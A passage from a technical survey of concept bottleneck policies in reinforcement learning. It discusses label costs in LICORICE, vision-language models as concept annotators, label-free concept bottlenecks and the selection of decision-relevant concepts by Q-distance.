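| Boxing | 1.00 (0.05) | 0.98 (0.14) | 1.00 (0.04) | 0.99 (0.09) |

The first change tests the argument about stale labels by using a single iteration, so that every label comes from the initial policy. This halves the reward in PixelCartPole. In Boxing it nearly triples the concept error but barely affects the score. The two grid worlds lose no reward, probably because they are so small that a random agent soon sees most of them. Labels do go stale, then, but how much this hurts depends on how much the trained policy differs from the initial one.

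Thinning matters most in DoorKey. Ye and colleagues measured the variety of the labelled frames by the average distance, in concept values, from each frame to its ten nearest neighbours. This distance was 1.12 with thinning but only 0.25 without it, because the labels then went to nearly identical frames.

The evidence for selection by disagreement is weaker than it looks. Removing it has the largest effect in DynamicObstacles, where the reward drops to 0.58, but the standard deviation over five runs is 0.53. Three runs at about 0.97 and two at zero would produce those figures. Two of the agents may have learned to stand still, which avoids any penalty in this game. Two failed runs out of five, compared with none for the full method, could easily be due to chance. The gain in DoorKey is more convincing because the rewards there vary much less between runs.

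### What the labels would cost

Ye and colleagues took the concept values from the games' source code or, for the Atari games, from the console's memory, so no person labelled any of these frames. They assume perfect human annotation in presenting the results, but people get tired, and few could give a boxer's position to within 5 pixels thousands of times in a row.

The budgets count frames, and each frame needs a value for every concept. In Pong, 5,000 frames with 7 concepts require 35,000 values. The table below converts this into working time, assuming a person needs 10 seconds per value. That figure is an illustrative guess, and the hours scale in proportion to it.

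| Game | Values to label, LICORICE | Hours, LICORICE | Hours, CPM |
|---|---|---|---|
| PixelCartPole | 2,000 | 6 | 44,000 |
| DoorKey | 3,600 | 10 | 133,000 |
| DynamicObstacles | 3,300 | 9 | 31,000 |
| Boxing | 24,000 | 67 | 333,000 |
| Pong | 35,000 | 97 | 194,000 |

At ten seconds per label, labeling Pong would take one person about two and a half weeks of full-time work with LICORICE and about a century with CPM. Ten seconds is more than enough to answer "is the door open?" but far too little to estimate a paddle's jerk, which nobody can see in a still image. An annotator would do better to click on the ball and paddle in several consecutive frames and let a program calculate the rest.

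In Pong, labeling the first 1,000 frames takes about 19 hours and is enough to reach 99% of the achievable reward. The remaining 78 hours of labeling make the concepts more accurate. Most of the labeling time therefore goes toward explaining the policy, and someone who only wanted a good player would stop early or leave out the bottleneck altogether.

LICORICE uses 2,000 to 13,000 times fewer labels than CPM, but that ratio slightly overstates its advantage. CPM does nothing to limit the number of labels it uses, and consecutive frames are so alike that most of those labels must be redundant. Nobody has reported how well CPM would do with only 1% of its labels, spread evenly over training. That would be a harder baseline than any of the three above.

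LICORICE needs fewer labels but more computing. In Pong, each iteration collects its 1,000 labels in five batches and trains five new concept predictors before each batch, for a total of 125 small networks over the whole run. Ye and colleagues don't time this step separately, but they report that a full run takes less than 20 hours for Boxing or Pong, less than 9 for PixelCartPole or DoorKey and less than 2 for DynamicObstacles, with under 3 gigabytes of graphics memory. This computing costs little compared with 97 hours of a person's time. Replacing the person with GPT-4o, a vision-language model, gave usable policies only in the two grid worlds.

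### Doing without labels

Another way to reduce labelling is to learn the objects without any labels. *Interpretable end-to-end Neurosymbolic Reinforcement Learning agents* (Grandien, Delfosse and Kersting, 2024) does this for SCoBots, which previously got their object lists from the game's memory. The object extractor is a network that learns to rebuild each frame from a background and a set of separate objects, using motion between frames as a further clue. A clustering step sorts the objects into classes, and a simple tracker follows them between frames. Fixed formulas then compute distances and speeds as before.

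In Pong, the best agents with this extractor scored 16.8 on average, against 19.0 for the best agents with true object positions and 16.4 for an agent that learned directly from the screen. In Boxing, the best score with the extractor was 65, against 97 with true positions and 90 from the screen. Grandien and colleagues conclude that the extractor is too inaccurate for Boxing and that errors accumulate along the chain of modules. Yet the extractor found objects slightly more reliably in Boxing than in Pong, so a good detection score doesn't guarantee a good policy. In a third game, Skiing, the extractor mistook many trees for the player, and the researchers didn't train an agent on its output.

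Each average covers only five test episodes, and LICORICE's 86 points in Boxing came from a different set-up. Even so, the gap suggests that a few thousand labels are worth having when an agent has to locate two fast-moving figures precisely.

### Richer images

All of these scenes are simple. The backgrounds hardly change, the objects are few, and each kind of object nearly always looks the same. Ye and colleagues expect difficulties in more complex environments, such as those where an agent must learn one concept before it can reach the frames it needs to learn another.

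As of October 2026, there seems to be no published concept bottleneck policy that combines camera images, learning from reward, a strict bottleneck of named concepts, and labels from people. Several projects come close. *HiMaCon* (2025) trains robot policies to predict concepts, but a separate branch of the network produces the actions without using those predictions. *CDE* (2025) uses the outlines of objects instead of lists of named concepts, which it criticises as specific to each environment, and treats a vision-language model's output as noisy supervision. *Prism* (2026) has a strict bottleneck, but its concepts are clusters that an algorithm found, and its input is a seven-by-seven Go board.

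A concept-based planner can be tested on a real road without taking images as input. In *Explainable deep learning improves human mental models of self-driving cars*, Kenny, Dharmavaram and colleagues (2024) put a concept layer into a car's planner, which receives a symbolic list of surrounding objects from a separate perception system.

In *Causal Concept Explanations for Deep Neural Models*, Rountree, Verma and colleagues (2026) start from pixels in a simulated car race seen from above. They take a trained driving policy, keep its image network fixed, and train a concept layer and a new action layer on top to imitate the original policy. Exactly one of three concepts (left, right or straight) applies at any moment. The image network had already learned to drive without concepts, so the experiment doesn't show whether a policy can learn to drive through a bottleneck. Each concept is also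 represented by a list of numbers that encodes how the concept appears as well as whether it is present, so the action layer receives more information than the three names convey.

The closest case with real camera images is a robot arm that does four kitchen tasks, such as heating bread and brewing coffee. *ConceptTree* (Wen, Liu and colleagues, 2026) feeds each picture to a fixed network pretrained on ordinary photographs, and a single linear layer turns the network's output into 11 to 21 yes-or-no concepts, such as "bread inside microwave". A decision tree, trained on demonstrations rather than reward, then picks the next skill, such as "close the microwave". Each task has 1,750 to 2,750 training frames. A vision-language model labelled one frame in 50, or 35 to 55 per task, and the rest inherited their labels from those frames.

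When the tree also received the concepts from the previous step, the robot completed, on average before its first wrong choice, 95% of the fruit-and-snacks task, 85% of the bread task, 95% of the cola task and 37% of the coffee task. A vision-language model that chose skills directly from the images completed 43%, 68%, 20% and 5%, respectively.

These are good results for so few labels, but the set-up avoids much of what makes policies hard to learn. The correct order of skills is the same in every run, and the arm returns to a standard pose before each picture. Separate controllers carry out the movements, working from images without concepts. Whenever the tree chose wrongly, the robot performed the correct skill anyway, so a mistake never led to an unfamiliar scene. Wen and colleagues didn't compare the tree with an ordinary network trained on the same image features and demonstrations,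 so the bottleneck's effect on performance is unknown.

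## Can a vision-language model supply the concept labels?

A vision-language model (VLM) can supply usable concept labels for some simple scenes, but the models tested so far are poor at estimating exact positions and speeds. When Ye and colleagues replaced LICORICE's perfect labels with answers from GPT-4o, the policies earned 83% and 88% of the maximum reward in the two grid worlds and less than 25% in the other three games.

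Some designers write the list of concepts themselves and use the VLM only to label their values in each frame, as a human annotator would. Others also have a model choose the concepts. For Wen and colleagues' kitchen robot, for example, a language model proposed concepts from a description of the task, and a VLM such as GPT-5.1 then answered yes or no for each concept in each picture it received.

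### GPT-4o as the annotator

Ye and colleagues left LICORICE and its label budgets unchanged and sent each selected frame to GPT-4o with written instructions. In the DoorKey prompt, they defined the coordinates, described the symbol for each object and warned that an open door may disappear from the image. They sent two consecutive frames for Boxing and four for PixelCartPole and Pong.

| Game | Reward, true labels | Reward, GPT-4o labels | Error in GPT-4o's labels | Error of the trained concept predictor |
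|---|---|---|---|---|
| PixelCartPole | 1.00 | 0.06 | 0.24 | 0.25 |
| DoorKey | 0.99 | 0.83 | 0.30 | 0.31 |
| DynamicObstacles | 0.99 | 0.88 | 0.13 | 0.13 |
| Boxing | 1.00 | 0.22 | 0.82 | 0.98 |
| Pong | 1.00 | 0.13 | 0.87 | 0.73 |

As before, the error is the mean squared error in PixelCartPole and the share of wrong values in the other games. To save money, Ye and colleagues checked GPT-4o on random samples of only 50 frames.

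In the first three games, the concept predictor was about as inaccurate as GPT-4o, so training did not average out the labelling mistakes. In DoorKey, the reward seems to depend on how many concept values are wrong and hardly at all on why. The Random-Q baseline, which had correct labels for poorly chosen frames, got 27% of the values wrong and earned a reward of 0.89. Disagreement-Q got 39% wrong and earned 0.76. GPT-4o's labels gave a result between those two.

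Collecting more labels doesn't reliably help when the labels are noisy. In DoorKey, the reward rose and the concept error fell as the number of labels grew, but in some other games both fluctuated.

### Why positions and speeds were hard

In PixelCartPole, GPT-4o's mean squared error was 0.01 for the cart's position, 0.01 for the pole's angle, 0.31 for the cart's velocity and 0.63 for the pole's angular velocity. The angle estimates are poor despite the low error, because the angle only ranges from −0.21 to 0.21 radians, or 12 degrees each way. A mean squared error of 0.01 corresponds to a typical error of 0.1 radians, or about 6 degrees. If the true angles were spread evenly over that range, answering "upright" every time would give a mean squared error of about 0.015, which is only slightly higher.

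Estimating the velocities requires comparing frames. The prompt supplies four frames and the last action, but not the time between frames. Even a perfect reading of the cart's positions wouldn't give its speed in the simulator's units, unless the model had memorized the time step from the simulator's code. Ye and colleagues likewise blame a lack of knowledge about this environment's physical quantities, along with the continuous values.

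In Pong, velocity, acceleration and jerk are calculated by successive subtractions starting from position, so small errors in reading positions also grow at each step. If every position can be off by 2 pixels, the velocity can be off by 4 pixels per frame, the acceleration by 8 and the jerk by 16. GPT-4o gave the wrong ball coordinates in 98% to 99% of cases, and the wrong value for the five other concepts in 78% to 95%.

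Pong's strict scoring may inflate these figures, but even with a 5-pixel tolerance in Boxing, GPT-4o got 67% to 93% of the values wrong, depending on the coordinate.

The vision-language model also mislabeled concepts in the grid worlds. In DoorKey, it was wrong about whether the door was open in 38% of the frames, even though this concept has only two possible values. The policy probably still worked because nothing but the agent moves in DoorKey, so a useless action wastes little more than a step, whereas a wrong push in PixelCartPole can make the pole fall.

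### Newer models

GPT-4o came out in May 2024, and much stronger models have replaced it since, so its results are weak evidence about what a VLM could do in October 2026.

*See, Symbolize, Act* (2026) tested GPT-4o and the 2025 models Claude-4-Sonnet and Gemini-2.5-Pro on identifying objects and their coordinates in Pong, Breakout and Space Invaders. It states that current VLMs do not yet reliably provide precise spatial understanding. *VS-Bench* (2025) makes the task easier by drawing coordinate axes on the Pong screen and giving full credit for any position within a radius of 10 units. That tolerance may be enough to tell whether the ball is far above the paddle, but it is too coarse for computing speeds.

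*VLM-AR3L* (2026) tested VLMs on comparison instead of measurement. The models saw two images and chose the one closer to a task's goal, so guessing would be right half the time. Gemini-2.0-Flash was right more than 70% of the time on every task, and the small model GPT-4.1-nano did worse on most of them. Such labels can help define a reward, but they don't give the value of any concept.

No one seems to have published a rerun of the LICORICE experiment with a 2026 model. A stronger model would probably identify positions and doors more accurately, but the prompt would still have to state the time between frames.

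### Letting a model choose the concepts

Oikarinen, Nguyen and colleagues (2023), in *Label-Free Concept Bottleneck Models*, automated both the choice of concepts and the labelling for image classifiers. Their method relies on CLIP, a model trained on captioned images. CLIP turns a picture or a phrase into a list of numbers, called an embedding, and a picture and a phrase that fits it get similar embeddings. The method also needs an ordinary trained image network, which supplies a list of features h(x) for each image x. It has four steps:

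1. GPT-3 proposes concepts. For each class, the prompts ask for the most important features for recognising it, the things commonly seen around it, and the broader categories it belongs to. A program then deletes phrases longer than 30 characters, near-duplicates, phrases too similar to a class name, and phrases that match few of the training images according to CLIP.
2. CLIP scores every training image against every remaining concept. The score of image i for concept j is P_ij = E_I(x_i) · E_T(t_j), where E_I(x_i) is the embedding of the image and E_T(t_j) is the embedding of the phrase.
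3. A linear layer W_c learns to compute concept values from h(x), so that each concept's values follow its CLIP scores across the training images. Afterwards, the program drops any concept whose values follow the scores too loosely on held-out images.
4. A second linear layer, W_F, learns to predict the class from the concept values. A penalty sets most of its weights to zero and leaves 25 to 35 per class, so that a person can read them.

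In step 3, let q_j be the list of concept j's values for all training images and P_j the list of its CLIP scores. Training maximises

sim(q_j, P_j) = (q̄_j³ · P̄_j³) / (‖q̄_j³‖ ‖P̄_j³‖),

where the bar means that the list has been rescaled to a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and the cube applies to each entry separately. Cubing gives the most weight to images in which the concept stands out. The cut-off for dropping a concept is a similarity of 0.45.

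On ImageNet, a large collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, the label-free model used 4,505 concepts and classified 72.0% of the test images correctly. The original network scored 76.1%, and a version of it with an equally sparse final layer scored 74.4%. On the bird photographs, the label-free model classified 74.3% correctly by species, compared with 76.7% for the original network. Each run took at most about 20 hours on one graphics processor.

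The method doesn't carry over directly to policies. It prompts GPT-3 with class names, but an action such as "push left" has no typical appearance for GPT-3 to describe. Wen and colleagues avoided this problem by starting from the task instead. Another limitation is that a CLIP score measures how well a phrase fits a picture, so it might roughly track "the pole leans left" but can't give the angle as 3 degrees. Oikarinen and colleagues expect the method to work best where CLIP works well, and recommend using existing expert labels for specialised images such as medical scans.

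### High accuracy with poor concepts

Good classification accuracy is weak evidence that the concept labels were good. Tapli, Bouniot and colleagues (2026) point out in *Rethinking Concept Bottleneck Models* that two linear layers in a row amount to one. The label-free model computes W_F W_c h(x), which equals W h(x) for a single matrix W, so its final decision has the same form as that of an ordinary linear classifier. The concept layer also needn't discard any information, because its 4,505 linear combinations of the ImageNet network's 2,048 features can preserve all of it.

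Tapli and colleagues then used random strings of letters as concepts. A linear model of this type still classified more than 85% of images correctly on a 100-class subset of ImageNet. When they added a non-linear step to the concept predictor, the choice of concepts mattered again. Random strings lowered accuracy by roughly 25 points, though the model still classified about 60% of images correctly.

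In *If Concept Bottlenecks Are the Question, Are Foundation Models the Answer?*, Debole, Passerini and colleagues (2025) checked the labels directly on three datasets that already had reliable ones. Shapes3d contains computer-generated scenes labelled with 42 concepts for colours, shapes and similar properties, and the task is to detect a red pill-shaped object. CelebA contains photographs of celebrities, and the task is to predict recorded gender from 39 concepts such as hair colour and glasses. The third dataset is the bird collection, with 112 concepts.

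CLIP, Grounding DINO (which finds objects that match a phrase) and LLaVA-Phi3 (a small VLM that answers questions about a picture) supplied the labels. Each cell below gives precision (the share of concepts marked as present that were present), then recall (the share of concepts present that the model marked).

| Source of labels | Shapes3d | CelebA | Birds |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 0.32 / 0.30 | 0.58 / 0.65 | 0.53 / 0.58 |
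| Grounding DINO | 0.18 / 0.64 | 0.56 / 0.54 | 0.97 / 0.90 |
| LLaVA-Phi3 | 0.13 / 0.13 | 0.69 / 0.67 | 0.92 / 0.66 |

The labels were worst for the plain geometric scenes, which a person would find easiest. Debole and colleagues suspect that these scenes look too different from the photographs in the models' training data. If so, VLMs may also label images of games and simulated robots poorly, and their accuracy on photographs would be a poor guide to their accuracy on these images.

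Debole and colleagues next trained bottleneck models with each kind of supervision, all with the same list of concepts. The first number in each cell is the F1 score on the task, which combines precision and recall. The second measures how well the predicted concepts match the true ones. Higher is better for both.

| Supervision | Shapes3d | CelebA | Birds |
|---|---|---|---|
| The datasets' own labels | 0.99 / 0.99 | 0.95 / 0.75 | 0.69 / 0.91 |
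| Label-free method (CLIP scores) | 0.96 / 0.31 | 0.99 / 0.41 | 0.68 / 0.25 |
| Grounding DINO labels | 0.52 / 0.24 | 0.98 / 0.32 | 0.60 / 0.79 |
| LLaVA-Phi3 labels | 0.54 / 0.17 | 0.95 / 0.51 | 0.66 / 0.43 |

The label-free model detects the red pill almost as well as the model with true labels, although its concept score is 0.31, compared with 0.99 for the other model. On CelebA, all three VLM-supervised models match or beat the ordinary bottleneck on the task, although their concepts are much worse. Debole and colleagues conclude that task performance and concept quality are not strongly correlated.

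Debole and colleagues describe the concept scores as areas under the ROC curve, where guessing gives 0.5, yet many of the averages are far below that. It would be strange for models to do this much worse than guessing, so comparing rows is safer than relying on the absolute numbers. The labelling models were small or old, and Debole and colleagues acknowledge that larger VLMs might do better but would need more compute.

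Bad labels hurt LICORICE's policies more than they hurt these classifiers, probably because in every game except PixelCartPole the action predictor receives a single category for each concept, while the classifiers pass on graded scores that can carry other useful information. Bad labels in such a policy tend to show up as a low reward, but a classifier can stay accurate despite them, so the designer may never notice.

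### Masks as noisy supervision

Concept-Driven Exploration, the method in *CDE*, assumes that the VLM will often be wrong. Its concept is a segmentation mask, which marks the pixels belonging to an object. For the task "Open the microwave door", GPT-4 names the microwave door handle as the object to look for. Grounded-SAM2, which combines Grounding DINO with a segmentation model, outlines the object in the first frame and tracks it from there. The robot arm receives only small images from a camera on its wrist, so the object is often out of view.

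The network computes an embedding from the camera image and learns to reconstruct these masks from it. It doesn't take the masks as input, because the policy would then take in their errors too. The reconstruction error also serves as an extra reward during training. This error tends to be larger in unfamiliar views of the object, so the robot learns to explore near the object.

The policy chooses actions from an embedding, which is also trained on the task reward and can contain anything useful in the image. After training, the predicted mask affects the action only by determining which embedding the policy uses. If the mask covers at least a small number of pixels, such as 20, the policy uses the embedding for "object visible", and otherwise it uses the one for "object not visible". Moving the mask to another part of the image would therefore not change the action.

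The simulated tasks were opening a microwave, opening a cabinet, turning a knob, flipping a switch and lifting an object. With masks from the VLM, the method outperformed all four baselines on every task except opening the cabinet. Its success rates in the ablation study ranged from 77% on the knob to 95% on lifting. A lifting policy also succeeded in 8 of 10 attempts on a real arm without further training.

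The VLM's masks were often wrong. Their quality is measured by the area that the predicted and true masks share, divided by the total area they cover together. This averaged 0.91 for lifting, 0.66 for the switch, 0.23 for the microwave, 0.17 for the cabinet and 0.01 for the knob. The policy still learned to turn the knob better than the baselines did, even though the VLM almost never outlined the knob correctly. This is encouraging for training robots with unreliable labels, but a policy's success is not evidence that its masks are correct.

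In a separate test with randomly flipped pixels, the method succeeded at least 70% of the time on every task, even with masks that were only 25% accurate. A policy that received the masks as input succeeded as little as 30% of the time. Random flips are probably easier to handle than a VLM's typical mistake of outlining the wrong object.

### Every frame or a chosen few

The cost of VLM labels depends mostly on how many frames need them. Prices differ between models and change often, so the table uses an illustrative price of one cent per query, with one query covering all the concepts in a frame. The last row uses ten actions per second, the rate in *AtariBench* (2026), which tests how well VLMs play Atari games.

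| When the VLM labels frames | Queries | Cost at one cent each |
|---|---|---|
| Every training frame, as CPM requires | 1 to 15 million per game | $10,000 to $150,000 |
| A chosen subset, as in LICORICE | 300 to 5,000 per game | $3 to $50 |
| Every decision after training | 36,000 per hour of play | $360 per hour |

Querying a VLM for every decision would also be too slow for many games. *AtariBench* notes that an enemy projectile in the game *Assault* reaches the player about 0.2 seconds after it appears. LICORICE and *CDE* avoid this problem because they need the VLM only during training.

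Labelling every training frame becomes practical with a smaller model that runs on the designer's own hardware. A *CDE* training run of 300,000 steps took about 8 hours on one GPU with masks from Grounded-SAM2, compared with about 4 hours with masks from the simulator, a difference of roughly a twentieth of a second per step.

The main difficulty with using a VLM to label a chosen subset is accuracy, since GPT-4o's labels for Pong were mostly wrong. Price is hardly an obstacle. At one cent per query, the 5,000 Pong frames cost $50, compared with the 97 hours of human work estimated earlier. Even at twenty times that price, the VLM would cost only about $10 for each hour of work it replaced.

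It makes sense to use some of the effort a VLM saves to check its labels. Debole and colleagues suggest asking people to label the concepts that the VLM handles badly, and *Concepts Worth Having* (2026) proposes refining VLM-guided classifiers with a small number of annotations. A simulator already provides the true values, so checking requires no manual labelling. Elsewhere, a person could measure a hundred frames by hand and compare the VLM's errors with those of a constant guess for each concept. In PixelCartPole, this comparison would have revealed the problem with the angle labels before any policy was trained on them.

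## Which concepts must the bottleneck contain for the policy to act well?

The bottleneck must contain enough concepts to tell apart situations that call for different actions. In the pole task, the list without angular velocity fails this test because f has to treat any two situations with the same concept values alike. The survey *Reinforcement Learning* calls this problem perceptual aliasing.

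When Wen and colleagues' kitchen robot heats bread, it uses the same skill more than once, so similar scenes can call for different skills at different stages. Without the concepts from the previous step, the share of the bread task that the robot completed fell from 85% to 36%. The VLM that chose skills directly from the images also did worse without information about the previous step (40% against 68%), so the concept layer did not cause the drop. In the fruit-and-snacks task, where the current picture largely determines the next skill, including the previous step's concepts made no difference.

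Classifiers have the same problem. *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (Espinosa Zarlenga, 2026) gives the example of a model that may fail to recognise reptiles if its list of concepts leaves out scales. Espinosa Zarlenga considers incomplete lists the normal case, because labels are expensive and nobody can foresee every concept a later task will need. Incomplete lists also make leakage more likely.

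Researchers study the effect of missing concepts by deleting some from complete datasets. *Residual Stochastic Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026), for example, cuts the bird dataset from 112 concepts to 22 and a dataset of animal photographs from 85 to 9. A flexible network doesn't necessarily make up for the missing concepts. *Measuring What Matters* (2026) trains a model on pictures of robots without giving it a concept for foot shape. The model represents each concept as a list of numbers. A probe could read foot shape from these lists with 99% accuracy, but the model made little use of it.

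### Measuring which differences matter

The bottleneck needs to distinguish two situations only if the difference between them affects which action the policy should take. The colour of the cart, for instance, doesn't affect which way to push it, so it needs no concept. *Selecting Decision-Relevant Concepts in Reinforcement Learning* (Raman, Milani and Fang, 2026) proposes a measure of which differences matter and an algorithm that uses it to choose concepts.

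Their measure uses Q-values. Q(s, a) is the return an agent can expect if it takes action a in state s and then follows its policy. A discount factor γ, a number below 1, reduces the weight of later rewards, so that a reward t steps ahead counts γᵗ times its value. The Q-distance between two states is the largest difference in Q-value for any action:

D(s, s′) = max_a |Q(s, a) − Q(s′, a)|.

The abstraction error of a concept predictor g is the largest Q-distance between two states to which g gives the same concept values:

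ε(g) = max D(s, s′) over all pairs with g(s) = g(s′).

The term "abstraction error" comes from state abstraction, which means grouping states and treating each group as a single state. If the abstraction error is zero, each action has the same value in all states that share a description.

Raman and colleagues illustrate this with four states arranged in a loop. At each step the agent moves left, moves right or stays. It earns 1 if the step starts in state 1 or 3 and 0 otherwise. The designer can give the policy only one concept, either "the state's number is even" or "the state's number is divisible by 3". The table shows the discounted return from each state under the best policy for each concept, with γ = 0.9.

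| State | Reward | Return with "even" | Return with "divisible by 3" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 10 | 9.1 |
| 2 | 0 | 9 | 9 |
| 3 | 1 | 10 | 10 |
| 4 | 0 | 9 | 8.19 |
| Average | | 9.5 | 9.07 |

If the bottleneck contains the concept "even", the policy can stay in odd states and move out of even ones, which is optimal. Staying in state 1 earns 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + … = 10, and moving there from state 2 earns 0 + 0.9 × 10 = 9.

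With "divisible by 3", states 1, 2 and 4 look the same, so the policy has to take the same action in all of them. Staying would trap it in states 2 and 4 without any reward, so the best it can do is keep moving, say to the right, until it reaches state 3. It therefore leaves state 1, where it should have stayed, and passes through state 2, which earns nothing. Leaving state 1 also lowers the return from state 4, because the policy passes through state 1 on the way to state 3.

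The abstraction error is 0 for "even", because states 1 and 3 have identical Q-values and so do states 2 and 4. It is 1.9 for "divisible by 3", because staying is worth 10 in state 1 but only 8.1 in state 2.

Q-distance is a stricter test than whether the best actions differ. A pole leaning slightly to the right and one leaning far to the right may both need a push to the right, but their Q-values differ because the second is closer to falling. In principle, a policy only needs concepts that separate states with different best actions. Raman and colleagues also want to separate states with different Q-values, because their performance guarantee depends on it.

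### How much the guarantee is worth

The guarantee limits how much return a policy can lose by acting on concepts instead of full states. If V* is the best possible return from a state and V_c is the return of the best policy that uses the concepts, then

V*(s) − V_c(s) ≤ 2ε / (1 − γ)².

*Near Optimal Behavior via Approximate State Abstraction* (Abel, Hershkowitz and Littman, 2017) proves this bound. The proof first shows that grouping states changes the Q-values by at most ε/(1 − γ). An action that looks best can therefore be worse than the best one by up to twice that amount. The agent may lose this much at every step, and summing the discounted losses multiplies it by another 1/(1 − γ).

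In practice the bound is usually too loose to help. Suppose rewards lie between −1 and 1, γ is 0.99 and ε is 0.01. Returns then range from −100 to 100, so states with a Q-distance of 0.01 are almost interchangeable. Yet the bound allows a loss of 2 × 0.01 / 0.0001 = 200, which is the largest loss possible. In the four-state example, it allows a loss of 380 for "divisible by 3", although no return can exceed 10 and the real loss is at most 0.9. Abel and colleagues call the bound meaningless once it reaches the largest possible return.

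A designer can still reasonably prefer concepts with a smaller abstraction error ε. In every task tested in *A Theory of Abstraction in Reinforcement Learning* (2022), policies lost more return as ε increased, though at different rates. But the designer can't use the bound to certify the resulting policy.

### Choosing concepts from a list

Raman and colleagues start from a concept bank, a list of K yes-or-no concepts, and choose k of them for the policy, because a shorter list is easier to read. Trying every combination quickly becomes impossible as the bank grows, since each one requires training a policy. Choosing 3 concepts out of 12 for CartPole would take 220 policies, and 57 out of 228 for Pong would take more than 10⁵⁴.

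Raman and colleagues prove that choosing the best k concepts is NP-hard, even if the concept predictors are perfect and the Q-values are known, so there is probably no efficient algorithm that solves every case. They construct a task from many pairs of states. The two states in a pair call for opposite actions, and each pair has its own reward. Each concept distinguishes the states in some of the pairs. The policy earns a pair's full reward if the chosen concepts distinguish its two states, and half of it on average if they don't. Finding the best k concepts is then equivalent to finding the k sets that cover items with the greatest total value, a problem already known to be NP-hard.

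Their algorithm, decision-relevant selection (DRS), works as follows:

1. Train an ordinary policy without concepts, and a network that estimates Q-values.
2. Let the policy play for 200,000 steps, and merge all states that agree on every concept in the bank. In Pong, this leaves 1,951 distinct states.
3. Compute the Q-distance for each pair of these states, and check whether the policy acts differently in them.
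4. Choose the k concepts that minimise Σ D(s, s′)(1 − Y(s, s′)), where Y is 1 if at least one chosen concept differs between the two states and 0 otherwise. The chosen concepts must also separate at least 75% of the pairs with different actions. If that is impossible, lower the requirement by 5 percentage points and try again.
5. Train the concept predictor on the chosen concepts, and then the new policy on its outputs.

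Selection took less than ten minutes in every environment. Raman and colleagues prove that one version of DRS achieves the smallest possible abstraction error, but they tested a different one. The version in the proof drops the 75% requirement and adds a rule that pairs with a larger Q-distance must be separated first. They left this rule out of the experiments because it made the results in CartPole worse. The tested version therefore minimises a sum over pairs, whereas the abstraction error depends only on the worst pair. A hundred confused pairs with a Q-distance of 0.1 add more to the sum than a single pair with a Q-distance of 5, so DRS may leave a rare but serious confusion in place.

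The DRS-log variant accounts for errors in the concept predictors. Suppose two states differ in one concept, which the predictor gets right with probability δ. The predicted values still differ if both are right or both are wrong, which has probability δ² + (1 − δ)². That is 90.5% at 95% accuracy and 74.5% at 85% accuracy. If the states differ in two concepts, each predicted with 85% accuracy, the probability that the predictions differ in at least one of them is 93.5%. DRS-log therefore favours concepts that are predicted accurately and keeps some overlap in which states they distinguish.

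The calculation assumes that errors are independent. It is also slightly optimistic, because when both values are wrong, the two states have swapped descriptions. The policy can still tell them apart, but in each state it may take the action meant for the other.

### How well the chosen concepts work

Raman and colleagues tested DRS on CartPole, MiniGrid's key-and-door task, Pong, Boxing, and Glucose, a simulation of setting insulin doses for a patient with diabetes. The concepts are thresholds on known quantities, such as "the ball's horizontal velocity is below −1". Each policy received a quarter of the concepts in the bank. The baselines selected concepts at random, by how evenly each concept divides the states ("variance"), or by how well each concept alone accounts for differences in Q-values ("greedy").

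With true concept values, DRS beat the best baseline by 159% in CartPole, 44% in Glucose, 28% in MiniGrid and 5% in Boxing, but it did poorly in Pong.

The large gain in CartPole partly reflects weak baselines. With three concepts and 95% accurate predictors, the score was 77 out of 100, or about 385 of the 500 possible steps. With two concepts, it didn't exceed 38. Ye and colleagues' policies balanced the pole for all 500 steps, but they received all four quantities as numbers, whereas three yes-or-no answers can distinguish only eight situations.

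For the image-based tests, a convolutional network learned the concepts from 50,000 steps of play, using correct values from the simulator as labels. It reached at least 95% accuracy on every concept except the velocity concepts in CartPole, where accuracy fell as low as 85% because a single image doesn't show speed. Both versions of DRS still scored at least 58% higher than the alternatives in CartPole. Raman and colleagues describe both as optimal in MiniGrid, Pong and Boxing.

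Oddly, DRS did better in Pong with imperfect predictors than with true values. Raman and colleagues suggest that the chosen concepts make better use of uncertainty. Another explanation is that the image-based policies received more information, because the predictors passed on unrounded scores. A score for "the paddle is above the middle" can also indicate how far above the middle it is, which a true yes-or-no value can't. The image-based results therefore don't cleanly measure how much prediction errors hurt performance.

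The concepts chosen in MiniGrid show why DRS helps. DRS picked three of the four concepts for the direction the agent faces, and the fourth presumably follows by elimination. The variance and greedy methods picked none of them. Direction alone is probably a weak indicator of how close the agent is to its goal, so methods that rank concepts one at a time can easily miss it. But combined with position, direction determines whether the agent should turn or walk.

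This advantage seems to be specific to policies. On the bird photographs, Raman and colleagues had DRS select 112 of the original 312 attributes. DRS and the variance method both chose the same 112 that people had selected by hand.

### How concept errors accumulate

A longer list of concepts separates more states but gives the concept predictor more chances to make mistakes. If errors are independent, the chance that every concept in a frame is correct is the per-concept accuracy raised to the power of the number of concepts. The columns below use the numbers of concepts from CartPole, MiniGrid and Pong.

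| Accuracy per concept | 3 concepts | 11 concepts | 57 concepts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 85% | 61% | 17% | 0.01% |
| 95% | 86% | 57% | 5% |
| 99% | 97% | 90% | 56% |

If a policy's 57 concepts were each predicted with 95% accuracy, it would receive a fully correct description in about one frame in twenty. Raman and colleagues found that this accuracy wasn't enough for near-optimal play in Pong, although it gave a score of 93 out of 100 in MiniGrid. The image-based policies in Pong may have done better because their predictors were more than 95% accurate, or because the scores were unrounded.

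A policy rarely needs every concept to be right. Many concepts in Pong are thresholds on the same quantity, so one wrong answer may shift the ball's estimated position only slightly. Errors are also most likely near a threshold, where the same action is often acceptable on either side. If f learns from g's predictions, it can give less weight to unreliable concepts. And f may use only a few concepts for each decision. Wen and colleagues' trees worked well on most tasks with fewer than four tests per decision. Four concepts that are each 95% accurate are all correct 81% of the time.

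An error in a concept that decides the action can make the policy act wrongly. In one of Wen and colleagues' examples, the bread was already in the microwave, but the concept "bread inside microwave" had a value of 0.555, just below the tree's threshold of 0.578. As a result, the tree's output was to open the microwave instead of closing it.

Experiments with classifiers show both effects. Park, Mun and colleagues (2025), in *An Analysis of Concept Bottleneck Models*, trained a model that predicted the 112 bird concepts with 96.5% accuracy. If its errors were independent, it would get all 112 right in only about 2% of photographs, yet it named the correct species in 74%. When they flipped 20% of the concept labels in training, concept accuracy fell only to 91.6%, but species accuracy fell to 50%.

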